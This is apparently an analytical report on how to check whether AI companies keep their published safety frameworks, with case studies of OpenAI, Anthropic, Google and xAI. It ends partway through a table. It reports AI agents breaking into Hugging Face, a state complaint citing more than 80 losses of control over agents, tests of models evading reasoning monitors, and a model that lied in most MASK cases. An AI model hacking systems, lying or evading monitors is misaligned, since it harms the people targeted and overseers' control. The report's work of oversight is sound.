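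The researchers also refined their criteria during scoring, when scorers disagreed. This made the scores more consistent but let the evidence influence the criteria. They could have avoided this by refining the criteria on two or three companies first and then keeping them fixed for the rest.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, had the six highest scores. They may be more careful or just publish more. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they had changed because of their commitments, compared with what they would have done otherwise. The scores don't measure this difference.

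### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous clause

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as reaching its High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it, but could not rule it out.

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the abilities that define each threshold, the risks they create and the safeguards they call for. At the High threshold for cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. According to the risk column, a model with cybersecurity skills at this level could get past OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human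 direction.

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that an adequate safeguards report on internal use would require. The company also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing the model without the required safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. A spokesperson said that the substitute tests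 and the company's experts had found no long-range autonomy in this model.

OpenAI's reading has some merit. The danger that the safeguards address seems to require both abilities, and there was doubt about the clause before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from when the framework was new, said that High cybersecurity capability "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

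The framework's wording still supports the critics' reading. A separate table in the framework already lists a misalignment report as the response to a model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity clause also applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would add little to that table. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not seem ambiguous to him. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), and argued that OpenAI had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading, because it could not rule out long-range autonomy.

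The result depends on two choices that the framework leaves open:

| | Autonomy counts as absent until tests show it | Autonomy counts as present until tests rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity is enough | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Autonomy is also necessary | Safeguards not required | Safeguards required |

OpenAI's position depends on the lower left cell. For cybersecurity, the company had handled doubt the opposite way, treating the model as High because it could not rule that out. The evidence was different, since the model had passed all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, while the substitute tests for autonomy had suggested that it lacked autonomy. But the Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work, which makes it harder to assume that this model lacked autonomy.

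"Large-scale" is also undefined. OpenAI described its monitoring as a large system that covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools. This suggests wide use, but OpenAI did not publish the number of users.

A coder should therefore enter "dependent on a disputed reading", with a note that the critics' reading fits the text better. The test fails when a clause is ambiguous, because the company can choose its interpretation after it learns which one it satisfies. OpenAI announced its reading in the same document that reported the model's results. Its claim that it had always meant this would be much more convincing if it had announced the reading months earlier, before any model came near the threshold.

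### One framework for the law and another for the company

The first step of the procedure, choosing the governing document, used to be trivial. It became difficult when developers began to keep two frameworks.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It kept its older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, and in February 2026 dropped that policy's promise to pause development. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

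OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its official framework under SB 53. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's legal document covers smaller incidents than its Preparedness Framework does. Like the statute, it applies to incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas "severe harm" in the framework begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the legal document contains fewer definite duties. It has no counterpart to the disputed clause on misalignment safeguards, and it commits OpenAI to mitigations only "as appropriate". If OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in June instead of February, the same conduct might have broken the voluntary framework while the legal document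 contained almost no duty to check it against.

Companies have a legitimate reason to separate their voluntary framework from their legal one, since a voluntary document lets them retain ambitious promises without risking a fine. Mowshowitz, although convinced that OpenAI had violated SB 53, complained that the law was punishing the company for making good initial commitments and being honest about not meeting them. But the separation may leave the most demanding rules without a legal penalty. OpenAI's legal framework does state that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", so a court might still give the voluntary one some weight.

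A checker should code the same conduct against both the voluntary document and the one enforceable by fines, and report the results separately. Duties that appear only in the voluntary document show which commitments the company was willing to make publicly but not to risk being fined for breaking.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The second dispute arose because there are two frameworks. OpenAI's legal framework names four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The framework sorts models into three tiers of increasing danger in every category except manipulation, because OpenAI had not yet worked out its approach there.

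The Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had then released three models, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, without giving any of them a tier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, confirmed that the system cards mentioned no tiers. The cards instead reported results under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied, and described the legal framework as explaining how its practices fit regulatory requirements.

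The allegation looks weaker once the text is split into clauses. OpenAI promised to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to review the tiers in each category before accepting any remaining risk. Both happen inside the company, so the code for each is "no evidence". OpenAI also promised to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports. Silence would count as a breach of that promise, but OpenAI did publish details, and it never explicitly promised to publish the tier.

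Some of the missing tiers are also easy to reconstruct. Tier 3 for cyberattacks has practically the same definition as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons likewise matches the High threshold.

The main gap is loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* does report alignment tests, including some on whether the model could evade monitors that read its reasoning, an ability that is part of the definition of tier 2. Readers can therefore see evidence relevant to the tier, but not which tier OpenAI chose or whether it chose one. OpenAI could also point out in its defence that the framework calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

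This is a failure of transparency, but it is doubtful that it breaches the published text, because a few qualifying words make a central part of the framework almost impossible to violate.

### Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think

The third dispute is about whether a product was new. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no new risk evaluations with the update.

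When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. In a second reply, Google said that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, and that the public could therefore use a model for seven days before Google released its evaluations.

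The timing makes that inference plausible but does not prove it. The jump in the score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC-AGI-2 tests visual puzzles rather than dangerous abilities, and because part of the difference from Gemini 3 Pro would come from longer reasoning, which Deep Think already had before the update. Comparing the old and new versions of Deep Think would be fairer. Still, an increase this large is a good reason to expect new evaluations, and "material" would mean very little if it excluded every such case.

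In the quoted clause, Google promised to run evaluations, but not to publish them. If its second reply is true, Google kept that promise, but outsiders have only the company's word for it, so the code is "no evidence". The two replies do not strictly contradict each other, but in the first Google gave no hint that new evaluations existed.

Whether the updated Deep Think was a new model matters more for the law. If it was, SB 53 required Google to publish summaries of its risk assessments on 12 February. A register of the model behind each product would quickly settle the question.

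### Watchdog reports and official action

All three disputes became public through the Midas Project, whose Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The dashboard also covers other developers, including xAI, which the Midas Project accuses of releasing a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. The tracker preserves evidence that might otherwise disappear, but, like the drug industry's complaint records, it can't be used to calculate a breach rate. OpenAI may appear repeatedly partly because of how much it publishes, since the best evidence against it in the first case came from its own system card.

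As of early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly ruled on any of the three. In February the California Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over a different matter, the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July. The department also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

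The lawsuit that followed in November bears more directly on whether OpenAI keeps its own rules. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The state must still prove this, and "internal policies" could include unpublished rules as well as the frameworks. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

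The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that no outside coder could have assembled. Many of these incidents may never have required a report. According to Fortune (2026), developers generally have 15 days to alert the state when a loss of control causes injury or damage, and 24 hours when it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Even a subpoena may not produce a full record. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its demands mainly with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

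## Rules rewritten before they apply, and results just under the limit

A company can avoid any recorded violation of its own rule without letting the rule restrain it. It can loosen the rule before the rule would require something it doesn't want to do, or make sure the results it reports fall just inside the limit. A clause-by-clause check will find no deviation in either case. The evidence is in the dates of successive versions of the rule and in results that cluster just inside the limit.

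### Climate targets that disappeared

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracks 1,041 companies whose greenhouse gas emissions targets ended in 2020. It counts 633 companies that met their targets, 88 that missed them and 320 that stopped reporting on them, more than three times the number that missed.

Among the companies with a known outcome, 88 percent succeeded. If all the others failed, the success rate was 61 percent. The true rate is probably in between. A company may drop a target because it has merged with another or adopted a stricter goal, but it has little reason not to report a success.

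Announcing the targets had brought the companies better press and better ratings. But the press covered only three of the 88 open failures, and the researchers found no clear reaction from investors or from the agencies that rate companies' environmental records. Targets are close to cheap talk if companies are rewarded for announcing them and not penalized for missing them.

A dated archive makes it harder for a company to remove a target unnoticed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, due in January 2027, was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic recorded it as complete in October 2026. The company runs this archive itself, so outsiders should still save their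 own copies.

### Comparing versions line by line

To test for rewriting, a coder compares each clause with its successor in the next version and marks the change as looser, stricter, neutral or unclear. The coder should not see the dates, because knowing that a change was made the day before a product launch makes it hard to judge impartially.

A company's own list of changes to its policy is not enough, because it can omit some. OpenAI published such a list when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the list omitted one change: OpenAI no longer required tests of fine-tuned versions of its models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) unless it planned to release their weights.

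The next step is to work out, from the company's system cards and public statements, how close it was to each limit when it made each change. If the timing of loosening is unrelated to the limits, loosening should be no more common when a limit is near. Suppose a company loosens its policy eight times in 24 months and is close to a limit for six of those months. By chance, about two of the eight changes would fall in those six months, and the probability of five or more doing so is just under 3 percent.

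That calculation treats each change as a separate decision. A new version that loosens ten clauses at once is a single decision, so the coder should count versions rather than clauses. Few AI developers have published enough versions for the result to be more than suggestive.

### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has the longest record. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued eight further versions by July 2026. It keeps the old versions online with a summary of most changes (Anthropic, 2026).

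The first version of Anthropic's policy matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them. The early revisions kept this promise, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

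The versions with the most important loosening are these:

| Version | Looser | Stricter | What was close at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between rounds of testing, up from three; no fixed list of tests; a wider exception for competitors' conduct | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; internal reports on abilities and safeguards | Anthropic had missed the three-month interval by three days |
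| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes | The ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic activated in May |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No protection required against theft by sophisticated insiders | Nothing | The ASL-3 safeguards, eight days away |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; stronger future safeguards only a recommendation to the industry | Regular public risk reports, which also cover some internal models; a published list of safety goals | A threshold for automating research that Anthropic found "increasingly difficult" to rule out |
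| 3.4, July 2026 | A narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff with access to full risk reports | Disclosure of every redaction | The narrowed threshold itself |

The change to the testing interval shows how hard it is to judge motives from the text. Anthropic volunteered that it had been three days late, said the delay had improved the tests, and extended the interval by three months to avoid rushed work. The extension may well be sensible, but it also means that the company responded to a small breach by allowing a much longer delay.

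The date of version 2.2 is the most suspicious, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which was supposed to protect a model's weights from theft, eight days before activating it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which contains the full change log, justifies the change on the grounds that the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little. The argument is reasonable, but nothing in it was specific to May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to invent such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people had understood the standard to cover even technical staff with authorised access to the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time available.

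### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to maintain the safeguards it had already built, whatever its competitors did. It turned more demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons for changing its policy's structure. Its tests could no longer show that some risks were low, but they couldn't show that the risks were high either, so it had a weak case for persuading others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And the safeguards needed at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining those safeguards so they were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

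Karnofsky also said that Anthropic's leaders thought models were reasonably likely to cross the next major thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, so admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

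The more severe a rule's consequences for a developer, the more the developer gains by avoiding them. If the developer also decides whether the rule applies, it has a reason to find that it doesn't. This matters for every method that relies on a developer's own findings.

Karnofsky also offered evidence that the old policy had sometimes bound the company. He believes that Anthropic's defences against *jailbreaks*, tricks users employ to get past a model's safeguards, became stronger than they would have been without the policy, because it made them a shared goal for many teams with other priorities. He saw the work himself, but he was also defending the rewrite. As for the pause, he did not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

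In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepted much of the diagnosis but still considered the change a broken promise. He argued that people had relied on the old policy when deciding whether to support the company or work there. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz preferred an open retreat to a silent change just before a release, but concluded that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent".

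Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, were critical at first but became more favourable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking the promise would have brought heavy public scrutiny. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it wouldn't follow. They also valued the new risk reports, but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

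All these writers doubted that the old promise would have produced a long pause. If they are right, it was a weak restraint at the highest thresholds well before Anthropic deleted it. Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made an extended and costly pause. Nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic also announced a six-week delay for its latest model and might extend the delay in January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Six weeks is short for Mowshowitz's test, and it is too early to know how long the wider pause will last, but both decisions show that a company can hold back models without having promised to.

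### Do the dates point to evasion?

Anthropic tends to loosen its policy when it is close to a limit. It released version 2.2 eight days before the ASL-3 safeguards took effect. It released version 3.0, which abolished the threshold for automating entry-level research, two weeks after saying it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached that threshold.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Since early 2025 Anthropic has nearly always been close to one threshold or another, so a rule change on almost any date would look suspicious. The immediate burden of crossing the abolished threshold was also modest, because the old policy mainly required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own aims. Anthropic had already published a report on much the same subject.

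Publication dates can also mislead. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it was published and before Anthropic had activated ASL-3. Such a long gap makes it less likely that the company changed the policy at the last minute to avoid a rule that was about to apply. But it also means that Anthropic let outsiders rely on the old promise for a year while senior staff worked to replace it.

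### OpenAI's revision and competitor clauses

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version may permit the same releases, but it replaced that score with the company's judgement of whether the risk is sufficiently low. OpenAI also moved persuasion from the framework's risk categories to other policies.

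OpenAI was also close to a limit when it revised its framework. In February 2025 it had warned that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It released o3 the day after the revision, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent as its first model with High biological capability. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to that model as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold, which counts against the charge of evasion. OpenAI plans to revise the framework again after GPT-6 Astra, and that revision will be a further test.

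The 2025 version also contains a clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such clauses answer a real concern, since a careful company that stops alone may simply hand the market to a careless one. They differ in what triggers them and in what happens when the evidence is unclear:

| Policy | When the company may hold itself to less | If the evidence about rivals is unclear |
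|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe | Keep the safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Keep the safeguards |
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Keep the safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Always, unless it has a clear lead or there is strong evidence that all relevant rivals are safe | No duty to delay |

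The last row shows the important change. Under the earlier clauses, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. Williams and Freund observe that it now starts from a lower level and needs a reason to go higher. Since companies rarely know much about one another's unreleased models, Anthropic will usually stay at the lower level.

OpenAI attached several conditions to its clause. It must confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition for outsiders, because it would create a dated record of when OpenAI relaxed the rule.

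One company's competitor clause can also trigger another's. Suppose two companies each keep their rule as long as the other does, but each has a 10 percent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other has dropped its rule. If the errors are independent, the chance that both rules survive five years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Independent inspection would make such errors rarer, but it wouldn't stop a rival that intends to go ahead. Karnofsky thinks such rivals exist, because some companies close behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity.

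### Telling learning from evasion

AI changes quickly, so companies need to be able to loosen their rules as they learn. Whether a particular change is justified depends on what the company learned. Dropping a safeguard doesn't make the public less safe if tests show that it doesn't reduce risk, but if the company has learned only that the safeguard is expensive or that rivals won't adopt it, the risk it was meant to reduce remains.

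Version 3.0 belongs mostly in the second category. Anthropic still recommends the stronger safeguards to the whole industry as what it would take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low, but it would not promise to adopt them alone. The company gave this reason frankly, and before the promise to pause had forced a decision. In the terms of the earlier model, though, Anthropic removed a limit because it expected the limit's shadow price to become very high.

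A company could make its good faith easier to check by delaying when any looser rule takes effect. If the rule applied only to models whose training began at least six months after it was published, the company could still correct its mistakes, but it couldn't loosen the rule to release a model that was already waiting. The delay matters because companies may otherwise loosen limits that constrain them, as Lehman Brothers and JPMorgan did when their positions ran up against internal trading limits. The company could also state in advance what evidence would justify tightening or loosening a rule.

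### How bunching tests work

A company can adjust its result to meet a limit instead of changing the limit. Accountants developed the standard test for this by studying profits, because investors treat a small profit very differently from a small loss.

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, divided the yearly earnings of American companies from 1976 to 1994 by each company's market value and sorted the results into narrow bands. Without manipulation the number of companies should change smoothly from one band to the next, so each band should hold roughly the average of its two neighbours. The test statistic is

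*z* = [*n*ᵢ − ½(*n*ᵢ₋₁ + *n*ᵢ₊₁)] / *s*

where *n*ᵢ is the number of companies in the band and *s* is the standard deviation that chance alone would give the difference. Take an invented sample of 10,000 companies with 300 in the band just below zero, 400 in the band to its left and 560 in the band to its right. The expected number is 480, so 180 are missing. Chance would produce a standard deviation of about 23, which makes the gap eight standard deviations wide.

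The real data showed a similar dip just below zero and a surplus just above it. Burgstahler and Dichev estimated that 30 to 44 percent of companies heading for a small loss reported a profit instead.

The shape of a distribution alone does not prove manipulation. Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 that dividing by market value, and leaving out companies with missing data, could create much of the gap, because investors value loss-making companies differently. Later work found that the gap largely disappeared after American accounting law became stricter in 2002. The arithmetic alone would hardly explain that, though companies also changed in other ways in those years.

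Bunching can also come from honest effort. A company heading for a small loss might cut its travel budget, just as an AI developer might keep training a model until it meets a safety limit and then stop. Bunching is therefore evidence that the limit constrains the company, but it can't show whether the company improved its actual performance or only the measured result.

To separate the two, researchers need a second measurement that the company doesn't control. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses banks' daily trading results. Banks report *value at risk*, a loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A lower figure reduces the capital regulators make them hold. But if the figure is accurate, losses should exceed it on about 0.6 days in a quarter with 63 trading days, and on four or more days in roughly one quarter out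 of 250.

The researchers found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure substantially more often in the following quarter. The under-reporting was worst at banks with large trading operations and during periods of stress across the financial system. To test whether the incentive was the cause, they used a rule that raises a bank's capital charge once its losses have exceeded the reported figure on too many days. They found that banks under-reported more when they expected to gain more from it.

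### xAI's honesty limit

xAI is one of the few AI developers to have published a numerical limit on a named public test. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 made it a condition of deployment that a model lie less than half the time on MASK. This benchmark first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else, and counts a lie when the second answer contradicts the belief.

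Soon afterwards xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied in 71.9 percent of cases. Gallagher reports that xAI justified this by saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The framework contained no such exception. In November 2025 xAI released Grok 4.1, which scored 49 percent in its "thinking" mode. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", which would suggest that the model lied more often than not, but xAI's model card lists it as a dishonesty rate, which puts the model just under the limit.

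xAI's result of 49 is not enough to show that the company aimed for a number just under the limit. This can be checked with a *sign test*, which here assumes that when nobody is aiming, results very close to the limit are equally likely to fall on either side. The probability that a single result falls just under the limit is then one half. The probability that five out of five do is (½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 percent, which would be a reasonable ground for suspicion.

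Even with five models, the analyst must decide in advance how close counts as "just under", and the models should be separate efforts, not variants of one. Checking many companies also makes a false alarm more likely. Among twelve honest developers with five such results each, the chance that at least one has all five under the limit is about 32 percent. And if a developer obeys a limit on release, it won't release models that exceed it, so the published scores will all be under the limit anyway. The analyst therefore needs the scores of every version the developer tested, including those it held back.

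The other xAI scores are inconclusive. Grok 4.1 without its thinking mode scored 46 percent. The older Grok 4 had scored 43 percent in the month when xAI set the limit, so the limit required no improvement from the company's main model at the time. xAI had also already released a model over the limit, at 71.9 percent, which gave it less reason to manipulate a later score, unless criticism of that release had made another such release more damaging.

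The 49 percent is uncertain. If the test used 1,000 questions, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 46 to 52 percent. An outside laboratory could check such scores, as trading losses checked the banks' figures, by retesting the models with fresh questions under the same conditions. The retests would differ from fair figures about equally in both directions, but would be consistently worse if the developer had chosen its most favourable runs.

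### An acceleration of 1.97 against a limit of 2

Anthropic produced an even closer result in 2026. One way for its models to cross the threshold for automated research is to contribute to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In version 3.4 of its policy, effective 8 July, the company clarified that the pace must double relative to the fastest sustained pace it had seen without much help from AI, so merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes would not count. In its August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

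The evaluator METR saw the unredacted report. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

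The second decimal place means very little here. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate of the recent acceleration was also about twofold, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, an analyst could have come out on either side of the limit, whether honest or under pressure. Anthropic narrowed the definition a week before the measurement date, which adds to the suspicion, but it described the change as the latest of several attempts to define a concept that had proved hard to define precisely.

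On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. A company determined to stay under the threshold would probably not have announced this. But according to Karnofsky, crossing the equivalent threshold under the old policy would have required a pause or a slowdown. Under version 3.4, it led mainly to security projects, closer monitoring and outside review. Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once the consequences of honesty were less severe, and the announcement fits that prediction.

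## Case studies of decisions where keeping the rule was costly

The best evidence that a rule binds comes from cases where a company gave something up that its rule required it to give up. Even then, the rule is seldom the only possible cause. A company might hold back a model because of its own policy, a recent incident, pressure from officials or legal concerns. Political scientists use *process tracing* to separate such causes within a single case. They reconstruct how a decision was made and compare each step with what they would expect under rival explanations.

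### How process tracing works

The researcher first defines the decision narrowly, because a phrase like "the company paused training" can cover several decisions with different causes. The researcher then lists the rival explanations, including any that the company would not volunteer, and writes down what the record should show if each were true: when the company acted, what reasons its managers gave, and what losses they accepted. The researcher collects the evidence only after this, and then judges how well it fits each explanation.

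The invented model B was ready in two weeks, but the company had promised outside testers six. If the promise caused the four-week delay, the testers must still have been working when the model was ready. Stephen Van Evera, in a 1997 guide to political science methods, called this kind of check a *hoop test*. An explanation that fails it is almost certainly wrong, but passing proves little, since a shortage of computers could also have delayed the model during those weeks. A message from the launch manager complaining that the finished model was waiting for the testers would strongly support the explanation. Van Evera called such evidence a *smoking gun*. Its absence would mean little, because people often don't write such things down.

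Bayes' rule puts both kinds of evidence on one scale. If *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on are the rival explanations and *E* is a piece of evidence, the probability of an explanation after seeing the evidence is

P(*H*ᵢ | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*ᵢ) × P(*H*ᵢ) / Σⱼ P(*E* | *H*ⱼ) × P(*H*ⱼ)

Evidence changes the probabilities only to the extent that it is more likely under some explanations than others. A company is about equally likely to write "safety is our priority" in a press release under all of them, so the statement barely changes the probabilities.

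### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's decisions about its model Astra in the summer of 2026 are the best available case, because the company had promised in writing to stop and then stopped some of its work. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised that at this level it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

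This clause requires OpenAI only to specify the standards before resuming, so the condition is weaker than it sounds. Other passages require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues. The framework does not define "development". It says OpenAI will start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide.

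In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical threshold. But when it announced the rewrite in August 2026, it already suspected that Astra had crossed that threshold.

### From the break-in to the release

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and on a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped its models from doing tasks in its research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then let the work resume case by case.

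On 25 July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted three outside experts who argued that the models in the incident had already reached the Critical threshold: Nathan Calvin of Encode, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. Johnson also said this could be disputed, because it was unclear whether the flaws the agents had exploited covered "all severity levels". That doubt affects only one of the two routes to Critical. The other depends on whether the attack was new and the target well defended, which are also matters of judgement. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level, and in August it said it had assessed Sol as High, one level below Critical.

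Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by 30 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI was therefore pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements.

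On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and released the model on 3 September.

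### Testing the four explanations

The order of events is the most useful evidence. The training pause had begun by 30 July, at least a week before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking four explanations for the pause equally likely. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Main cause of the training pause | Probability before | Chance that the pause would come before the finding | Product | Probability after |
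|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framework's promise to halt | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 7% |
| The Hugging Face incident | 25% | 80% | 20% | 53% |
| Government pressure | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 20% |
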